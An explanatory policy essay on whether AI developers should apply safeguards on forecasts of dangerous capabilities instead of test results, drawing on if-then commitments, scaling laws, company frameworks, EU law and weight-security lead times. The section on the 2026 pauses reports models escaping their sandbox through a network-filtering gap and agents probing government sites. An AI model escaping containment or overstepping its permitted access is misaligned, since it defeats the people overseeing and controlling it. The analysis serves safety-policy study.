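# Triggering AI Safeguards on Forecast Rather Than Observed Capabilities

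## What a safeguard trigger is and what a forecast would change

Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have been publishing policies that tie their safety measures to what the models can do. Usually, the company promises stronger safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous ability. These safeguards might include misuse filters, security against theft of the model, closer monitoring or a pause in the work. Companies mostly learn whether a model has the ability by testing it after they have trained it. A forecast-based policy would instead require the safeguards when scaling trends, small pilot runs or expert forecasts indicate that a coming model will have the ability.

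Suppose that in January a developer is about to start its largest training run. Its current model still fails the harder tests of whether it can help with biological weapons, but each model has done better than the last, and the company's staff estimate a 60% chance that the next one will cross its biological-weapons threshold. Training will end in August, and the company hopes to release the model in October. Adequate safeguards for a model past the threshold have a lead time of nine months from the decision to build them. If the company decides now, it may take nine months to build safeguards the model doesn't need. If it waits for the new model's test results, it may have a finished model in the autumn that it can neither release nor safely store.

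### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky worked on the current framework in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and described it in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if they are not. X is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets such thresholds at the point where someone with access to the model could do severe harm much more easily than with existing tools.

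Karnofsky's worked example is close to our developer's problem. The threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, so that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to the paper's notes, this person likely has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance could be anything above 10%. Once a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. Filters alone would not be enough, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements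 should not release the model or even keep it, which Karnofsky thinks probably means pausing further development at the first warning signs.

Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that a developer can adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk looks plausible, without an if-then commitment. These commitments are for safeguards that are costly or need long preparation, and the timing of the trigger matters most for those.

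The framework appealed to people largely because they could sign up to it without agreeing on when dangerous models would arrive. Someone who thought they would arrive within a year could expect safeguards soon, while someone who thought they never would was agreeing to little more than some testing. A forecast trigger loses part of this advantage because the parties must agree on a prediction, or at least on a way of making one.

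Support for the framework has also weakened since 2024. Anthropic (2026), whose 2023 policy was the first of its kind, issued a third version in February. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that it drops many earlier commitments and that Karnofsky, who argued for the change, now thinks the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one of the company's reasons was that the burdensome consequences of reaching a threshold gave it an incentive not to declare one reached. Triggering safeguards on a forecast instead of a test result would not obviously remove that incentive.

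### How developers train and test a model

Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, often measured as the number of calculations performed. Pretraining uses the largest share of a model's data. During this stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

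Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p to the word that comes next, its loss on that word is −ln p, and developers report the average over a large sample. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Some developers call the average loss log-perplexity.

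A scaling law is a curve fitted to such results. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a / C^b

where L is the loss, C the compute, L₀ a floor that extra compute cannot remove, and a and b constants that researchers estimate from data. If b were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor. This gives the developer something to work with in January. It can train a few small models, perhaps with a thousandth to a hundredth of the planned compute, fit the curve to their losses and read off the loss of the big model before paying for it. The small trainings are pilot runs.

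The developer wants to know the model's downstream capability, or what it can do on real tasks, and loss is only an indirect measure of this. After pretraining, models go through post-training, in which developers train them further on chosen examples or reward them for good answers (reinforcement learning). This can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining loss. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The wording of a request also affects performance. Bengio and colleagues note that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

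Capability evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. For biological weapons, the ideal test would give ordinary people a laboratory and the model and see whether they could make the weapon, but nobody can run that test. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes substitutes. Novices could attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model's help. A human expert could play the part of a future model, so that researchers learn where advice helps most. The least expensive substitute is to have the model answer questions on biology and chemistry.

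The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy biology exam almost certainly could not guide a novice through making a weapon, provided that the testers tried hard to get its best performance, but a model that passes may not be able to either.

### Observed, precautionary and forecast triggers

This gap between failing and passing is why the wording of a trigger matters so much. There are three versions:

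- An observed trigger requires safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed the threshold.
- A precautionary trigger requires safeguards once tests can no longer rule out a crossing.
- A forecast trigger requires safeguards once someone predicts a crossing, with a stated probability, by a stated date or model.

Suppose T is the threshold and c is the true capability of an existing model. An observed trigger fires when P(c ≥ T), given the tests of that model, is close to 1. A precautionary trigger fires when the same probability is no longer close to 0. A forecast trigger fires when the probability that a future model will reach T, given everything known beforehand, is at least a cutoff q.

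Suppose the developer in the example uses a forecast rule with a 50% cutoff, runs quick tests in September, and gets the results of a trial with human novices in December. (Large trials of this kind can take months to plan, run and analyse, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026).) Suppose also that the developer holds back the release until the trial is over, and that the model really has crossed the capability threshold.

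| Trigger | What sets it off | When it fires | Safeguards ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, cutoff 50% | The 60% forecast | January, before training | October |
| Precautionary | The new model passes the quick tests that earlier models failed | September | June of the next year |
| Observed | Novices succeed in the trial with the model's help | December | September of the next year |

With a cutoff of 70%, the forecast trigger would not have fired in January. The ranking of the triggers also changes if the model turns out not to have crossed the threshold. In that case the observed trigger has required only testing, while the forecast trigger has made the company build safeguards that this model did not need. The precautionary trigger may well have done the same, since the quick tests cannot distinguish a model just short of the threshold from one just past it.

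Bengio and colleagues report that several developers used the precautionary version in 2025, applying heightened safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. Karnofsky's *Sketch* proposes a similar rule based on "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practicably run. It argues that if a model does well even on these, developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability in question and act on that.

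Actual rules often mix the types. Many if-then commitments include a buffer, setting the alarm somewhat below the level the company considers dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which the Carnegie Endowment paper quotes, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) and aimed for a buffer worth a sixfold increase. The rule relies on test results, but it also depends on a forecast that no model will get from the alarm level to the danger level within a sixfold increase. If abilities can jump, the buffer may be too small.

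METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, has a more openly predictive rule. It requires safeguards when a model has a hazardous capability or when the developer cannot produce reasonably strong evidence that it does not. Before the next scale-up, it also requires a written case, approved by a third party, that the larger model will not cross any threshold for which safeguards are missing. Our developer could not write that case with a 60% chance of a crossing, and probably not with 15% either. This is a forecast trigger that requires the developer to show that a crossing will not happen, so it would fire far more often than one with a 50% cutoff. Some companies already use forecast wording in their own frameworks. OpenAI's covers models "forecasted to reach" its highest level, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety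 Frameworks* (2025).

### What the forecast is about

"We forecast a crossing" can mean several things, and a rule has to choose between them.

A forecast may give the date when models will have a dangerous ability. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky imagines a company that expects such models in N years and staffs its security teams accordingly. Dates suit that kind of planning but are awkward as triggers, because they depend on budgets and release schedules as well as on the technology, and a company can move them by postponing a training run.

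A forecast about the next model avoids this. It takes the compute, data and post-training of a planned run as given and predicts whether the resulting model will be past the threshold. The 60% in the example is a forecast of this kind. The company can check it within months, when it tests the model, though the check is only as reliable as the tests.

A safeguard trigger can also rest on a forecast of harm rather than of capability. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) makes the fullest proposal of this kind. It argues that the demonstrated abilities used in if-then commitments may be poor proxies for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in abilities that nobody measured. It proposes that regulators watch quantities such as the probability of a biological disaster if a company deploys a given model. One precisely specified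 example is the probability that, if a hypothetical GPT-7 goes on general release before June 1, 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, an incident to which the model contributed substantially will have killed at least a million people by June 1, 2029.

The probability of harm can differ greatly from the probability that a model crosses a threshold. Roughly, the added risk from a model is the chance that it crosses the threshold multiplied by the chance that crossing leads to disaster, which depends on how many people want such weapons and what other obstacles they face. In principle, harm is the better basis for a decision because it is what everyone wants to avoid, but it is much harder to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the lack of historical data as one reason most companies set thresholds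 on capability. Forecasts of harm are also hard to check, because disasters are rare and largely unprecedented. Abaluck would therefore score forecasters on more frequent events, such as benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster.

### Where the forecast comes from

The simplest method is to plot the test scores of successive models against time or compute and extend the line, as METR asks companies to do for hazardous capabilities in its template. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a variant in which researchers use human trials on older models to learn which scores on cheap benchmarks correlate with real help to a wrongdoer. They could then use benchmarks alone to estimate how much a new model would help, and run a new trial when the estimate passes a preset level. That variant needs a model to test, so it would save our developer time in September but not in January.

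Pilot runs are available in January, and extrapolating from them predicts loss well. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that sudden transitions during training make such extrapolation fail for individual abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which loss declines smoothly while an ability arrives abruptly, though its title indicates that it does not treat the problem as hopeless. The survey also discusses attempts to predict whether a model will memorise a particular passage of its training data. A false alarm in that case wastes one cheap trial run, whereas a missed warning results in a full-sized model that leaks the passage.

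Finally, people or AI systems can forecast by judgement, weighing trends and pilot results along with factors that trend curves leave out, such as a new training method. Abaluck would give several AI systems read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes, and have them continually update their probabilities. Skilled human forecasters would check these forecasts until the AI systems matched their skill.

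A forecast, however it is made, can be the basis for a legal or contractual duty only if someone can later check whether it was right. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* sets a demanding standard, under which forecasters say in advance when the ability will arrive, give an honest range of uncertainty, and count false alarms on models that never acquire it. Over many forecasts, one can then check calibration, meaning whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. If a single forecast gives a 60% chance of crossing a capability threshold and the model doesn't cross it, that is very weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

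### Where the positions part

Almost everyone accepts that some safeguards take long to build and that tests come late. They disagree about whether anyone can predict a specific dangerous ability, as opposed to a model's loss, well enough to justify expensive action. Sceptics would rather wait for evidence, or set limits on something measurable in advance, such as compute. People also disagree about who should make the forecast. A company that pays for the safeguards, and can pick among several defensible curves, has reason to pick the one that crosses the threshold latest. Proposed remedies include pre-registration (depositing the data, method and decision rule before the result is known), public scoring and outside forecasters. Whether these could correct for that bias is partly an empirical question, and central banks, disaster-relief agencies and public-health bodies have more experience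 with it than AI companies do. Someone still has to choose the cutoff, which depends on how bad a missed crossing would be compared with a needless delay.

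## What developers and laws already do with forecasts

Developers routinely forecast what their coming models will be able to do, mostly to plan their safety work. Several times since early 2025, a developer has warned that it would probably need stronger safeguards, then put them in place before its tests showed that a model had crossed a capability threshold. No developer was obliged to act on its forecast in these cases, and the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no forecast probability at which the company must act. European Union law does require developers to act on a forecast, but the forecast is of training compute and the required action is to notify a regulator.

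A developer can act on a forecast by setting a dated goal. In February 2026, Anthropic reasoned that it might later face attackers more sophisticated than those it could then simulate. It set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of breaking its own biological and chemical filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Missing the deadline would have been embarrassing but would not have stopped a release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October.

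The rules that can stop a release mostly depend on capabilities a model has already shown. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Amazon applies safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed one. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, regardless of release plans. The Critical rule is hard to follow without some prediction, because a company cannot protect a model during training unless it suspects beforehand that the model will reach that level. This is presumably why the framework refers to models "forecasted to reach" it. OpenAI decides how likely that must be.

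### Warning levels between tests

Google DeepMind's framework builds a small forecast into its tests. Version 3.0, from September 2025, defines critical capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. The company runs early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold below the critical level. It aims to set the threshold low enough to trigger an alert if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

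How low that has to be depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a company's models gain 5 points a quarter on some test, the critical level is 80 points, and the company tests every quarter. An alert at 75 is then enough, since no model can get from below 75 to above 80 between two tests. But if safeguards take nine months to build, the alert has to be at 60. In general,

A = T − g(Δ + L)

where A is the alert, T the threshold, g the expected gain per month, Δ the months between tests and L the lead time. DeepMind's definition covers Δ and leaves out L. It also works only as long as g does not rise, although the company can move the alert if progress speeds up.

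Anthropic's 2023 policy set its margin in advance as a sixfold buffer, but the company could not make this work. In October 2024 it disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give the confident predictions this required. It had relied on observation and rough prediction instead. Anthropic thought this posed little risk as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

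The revised policy of that month asked for less precision. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff now had to give informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results on the same tasks. Full assessments were still due at every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in post-training. The estimates had some indirect force, because the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and this would be harder for a model expected to improve quickly before the next assessment. The company had also committed to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, a commitment that GovAI describes as present in the versions before 2026.

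Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, contains neither the fourfold interval nor the informal estimates. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it must set out its plans for monitoring and reducing risk, but it does not have to predict what the next model will be able to do.

### Acting before the tests are conclusive

In three cases from 2025 and early 2026, a developer warned in public that a crossing was coming and then applied the safeguards.

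In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its next tier of protections, called ASL-3. They included filters that check requests and answers as they are produced, slower monitoring for patterns of misuse, and a procedure for quickly patching newly discovered jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals). When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need these protections. It released that model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 with ASL-3 in place. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but said it could not rule this out, although it had been able to for every earlier model.

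So the trigger in May was precautionary, and the forecast had its effect earlier, while Anthropic was building the safeguards. On May 14, days before the release, Anthropic also amended ASL-3 so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That reason may well be sound, but a developer that can see a threshold coming can use the time to narrow the safeguards as well as to build them.

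OpenAI's first case followed the same course. METR quotes OpenAI's judgement that, before mitigations, models such as deep research, a research agent released in early 2025, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that kind of help.

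In December 2025, OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity, saying it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High capability. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated this way, and OpenAI again said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

None of the three releases came with a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, so they are weak evidence about whether the forecasts were right (a later section scores such forecasts). They are better evidence that a forecast can be useful without being precise. Both companies said roughly "soon", without a percentage or a date, and that was enough to get the safeguards built in time.

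Anthropic made a firmer promise when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. It committed to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, because it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the assessments were becoming more subjective than it liked. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had determined that the model did not cross the threshold. The commitment depended on comparing two models, which is much easier than determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. But it required only a report, and few companies would promise something as costly as a pause on the same terms.

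### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's current rule on automated AI research makes the clearest use of a forecast in any company's framework. One way to meet the threshold is for a model to be capable of replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the speed of progress.

Anthropic defines the doubling as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. If compute normally grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubled progress would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. The company compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for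 a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Much of this is prediction, and even the baseline is partly an estimate of how fast the work would have gone without AI.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing for its stock-market listing, which bases the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what the company had observed from current models. On November 2, the filing had warned that the company might imminently meet the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold.

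By then, it had become difficult to wait for observed results. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The figures come from existing models, so the research behind a faster trend is already done by the time they show it.

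This is a forecast trigger, but it lacks most of the details an outsider would need to check it. The filing does not name the future models or give a probability, a date or the size of the acceleration it expects. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster.

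The consequences are also limited. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI-development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems, and systematically check its models' behaviour. It says it cannot commit unilaterally to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also require a review at any time.

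An appendix on competitors contains something closer to a binding forecast trigger. If Anthropic has developed "or will imminently develop" a model past this threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic can forecast its own next model from its own data, but its forecast of competitors' models depends on companies that publish little about their plans. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, the commitment does not apply, whereas under a precautionary trigger uncertainty would make a company do more. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the scenario holds and will have to use its best judgement. A second commitment, to match competitors who have strong safety measures, also requires strong evidence about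 them.

### What set off the pauses of 2026

OpenAI has paused training twice in 2026, both times because of an incident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company halted some frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running risky models. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects this pause with agents that had behaved in ways the company did not expect. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to an escape on September 20, when an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment.

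Both pauses began after incidents, rather than with a forecast or a test showing that a model had crossed a threshold. Incidents are compelling observations, but they come later than any test and may involve real damage. They also show both what a model can do and what it will do, the second of which a capability threshold does not measure.

Anthropic's halt of November 30 had a more forward-looking reason, a concern about lead time. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. The decision was voluntary, and Anthropic's policy expressly allows such decisions.

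### METR's template

METR's template relies on forecasts much more than any of these frameworks do, and it uses them differently in each of its two stages.

In the first stage, while the company's models are still well below the best models of early 2024, the company runs inexpensive benchmarks in general ability, biology, hacking and AI research. It fits scaling laws to the scores to forecast how much training compute a model would need to exceed the thresholds. It periodically gives these forecasts to its chief executive and staff, and consults an outside auditor about them every three to six months. At this stage, the company uses them only to prepare people. The stricter second stage starts when a model actually reaches one of the thresholds, or when the company has specially trained it on biological or chemical data.

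In the second stage, forecasts can stop a training run. Suppose a company's last three models scored 40%, 50% and 60% on a test of hazardous biology, each trained with four times more compute than the last, and the threshold is 70%. If the trend continues, another fourfold increase would reach the threshold, so the company cannot scale tenfold until the safeguards for that threshold exist. A threefold increase would take the score to about 68%, and the company would have to persuade a third party that a forecast from three results is precise enough to rely on a two-point margin. The company must also stop improving a model beyond the amount of scaling that the approved case allows. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt further frontier development.

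METR calls this an example draft, leaves the thresholds blank, and warns that the second stage may not be adequate for companies at the frontier. The draft shows that such a rule can fit in a few pages, but a company would still have to do the hard parts, such as choosing benchmarks that track the real danger and finding a third party able to judge the forecast.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the only forecast-based duty that a developer cannot drop by revising its own policy. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that a model will meet it, so the duty can begin before training does. The drafters reasoned that companies know roughly how much computing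 power a large training run will use because they have to reserve it well in advance.

The rule works because the developer itself decides how much compute to buy, and could predict the amount within a modest margin on the day it signed the contract. The developer does not choose a model's ability to help build a weapon in the same way, and cannot predict it as closely. Notification only brings the model under the systemic-risk regime, which requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it. The Act does not tie specific safeguards to forecasts of specific abilities, and the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute.

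The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance with those duties, covers capabilities in more detail. Signatories divide each risk into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, and METR quotes the requirement that at least one tier be higher than the model has reached. They must also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on joint forecasts with other developers, but signatories must state its assumptions and uncertainties. This obliges them to forecast dangerous capabilities. However, the mitigations in their frameworks are for when a model reaches a tier, so estimating an 80% chance of that by next spring does not itself require them to build any. California's SB 53 requires less of large developers, who must publish how they assess whether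 a model *has* capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

In the United States, the nearest federal counterpart is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees. Such evaluators could read a company's internal forecasts, which the public cannot, but that access would not let them make the company act on what they read. Amodei also wants legislation to add speed limits on AI improving itself without human involvement.

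The companies are also considering limits that would apply before a dangerous ability appears. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan welcomes the idea with reservations in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

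## The case for acting on a forecast

The case for forecast triggers is mostly an argument about time, and people can accept it without thinking that anyone can predict AI progress precisely. It has four premises:

1. Some safeguards take many months, or years, to build.
2. A company's models can go from clearly below a capability threshold to past it in less time than that.
3. Tests find a crossing only after it has happened.
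4. Some of the harms that thresholds exist to prevent, such as theft of the model or misuse inside the company, can occur before release.

A developer that waits for its test results will therefore have a dangerous model for some time without the safeguards it said such a model needs. This follows if all four premises hold for the same safeguard and threshold. Often they don't, so the case for acting on a forecast is much stronger for some safeguards than for others.

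### A threshold nine months away

METR describes models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on mostly software-related tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a company's threshold is 167 hours, or one working month, and the safeguards for a model past it take 12 months to build. (Both numbers are invented.)

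Going from 27 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 9.5 months, so models would reach 167 hours in early September 2027. To have the safeguards ready by then, the company should have started in early September 2026, about 2.5 months before METR published its figures. With an observed trigger, it would start in September 2027 at the earliest and finish in September 2028. By then, on the same trend, the horizon would be about 1,700 hours, ten times the level the company thought it could not handle safely.

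The general rule is to fire when

P(τ ≤ t + L) ≥ q

where t is today's date, τ the date of the crossing, L the lead time and q the probability cutoff. The forecast looks exactly as far ahead as the safeguard requires. If a threshold calls for several safeguards, each has its own lead time and so its own starting date.

The 9.5-month estimate is less certain than it looks. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, often from only a few attempts, and then treats the estimate as exact. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, that is 1.2 doublings, so the crossing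 could be about 5 or about 14 months away.

We can illustrate how this affects the rule by assuming the crossing date is normally distributed with a mean of 9.5 months and a standard deviation of four months.

| Lead time | Chance of a crossing within it | With a 50% cutoff, building should start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | in 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 19% | in 3.5 months |
| 12 months | 73% | 2.5 months ago |
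| 24 months | over 99% | 14.5 months ago |

The uncertainty matters most for the six-month safeguard, because a 15% cutoff would require it now but a 50% cutoff would not. For the two-year safeguard, almost any cutoff leads to the same decision.

What the threshold measures matters more than either kind of error. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If a ratio of 33 also held at 50% success, and the company's threshold referred to a month of real research, the crossing would be five doublings further off, or about 28 months away. The company could then wait more than a year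 before starting work on a 12-month safeguard. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which would delay the crossing further. For a threshold on hacking, where a task often has a clear goal and an attacker can retry many times, the METR figures may be more accurate.

### How long safeguards take

Safeguards against model theft by governments have the longest lead times. RAND, a research institute, rates the protection of model weights on a five-level scale. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal groups, and level 5 (SL5) to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for level 5, written for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. It assumes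 an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Their first draft focuses on measures that companies must plan years in advance, and says that such capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". The weights would sit in enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy a single facility, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would stop thieves from extracting the weights even if every other defence failed. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The AI chips would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the host computer. Chip makers need years to add such features, so an AI company has to approach them during the chip's design. Part of the standard depends on research that may not succeed,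 such as work on reliably detecting malicious content in training data.

Other work also supports acting on a forecast. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models at level 5. IFP, a think tank, has proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that level 5 could take five years of research and development.

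No AI company is known to have built a level 5 facility, so these are judgements rather than records, and they come from people campaigning for more security. The companies' progress so far is consistent with them. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies are at or just below level 3, more than two years after RAND published the scale. That could be because they gave security low priority as much as because the work is difficult.

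The gap that the argument predicts may already exist. Thiergart and colleagues say that a primary use for level 5 is at an AI company approaching fully automated AI research, and the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. The threshold that Anthropic declared met in November requires only a doubling in the speed of progress, well short of full automation, so the company might not need level 5 yet. But if it needs level 5 within a year, a trigger based on observed capabilities will have come far too late.

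A forecast trigger might have been too late as well. With a five-year lead time, the company in the example should have started in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Very few people then would have given models a 50% chance of doing a month of skilled work by 2027. For safeguards this slow, the rule helps only if it triggers at a modest probability, which means accepting many false alarms.

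The task force proposes shortening the lead time by having companies do the slow preparation now, so that they could activate level 5 within six months of deciding to. In the example, a six-month lead time moves the start from 2.5 months ago to 3.5 months from now. Companies still need a reason to pay for the preparation, but a rough belief that dangerous models are plausible within a few years is enough.

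*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends a similar split. It argues that measures against dangerous capabilities should depend mainly on demonstrated capabilities, but that policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and that governments and companies should build the means of responding in advance, because being caught unprepared is much worse than building evaluation infrastructure too early. This reasoning is persuasive for evaluation infrastructure, which is cheap. It is less persuasive for air-gapped data centres, and weaker still for a pause, where a company could lose months of its lead over competitors to a false alarm.

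Misuse filters are much quicker to build. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections were running about seven months after it published its plans for them, though some of the work probably began earlier. Once a company has built filters for one model, it can adapt them for the next in far less time, so it has much less reason to use a forecast trigger until it needs a higher level of protection. Small companies may take a long time to reach even the moderate levels. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, says in the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that some developers have fewer than 30 employees and might have to stop all research and put everyone on security.

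### Why test results come late

Part of the delay is administrative. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, publication can come much later, and METR does not evaluate every notable model. A delay of a few weeks is small compared with a 12-month lead time.

A bigger problem arises when models outgrow the tests. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it needed harder ones to reach 27 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars. Doing the same for 167-hour tasks would take 16,700 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. A leading AI company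 could afford this and split the work among many people, but each attempt would still take someone a month. If test designers start only when models are near the threshold, the test may not be ready before models cross it.

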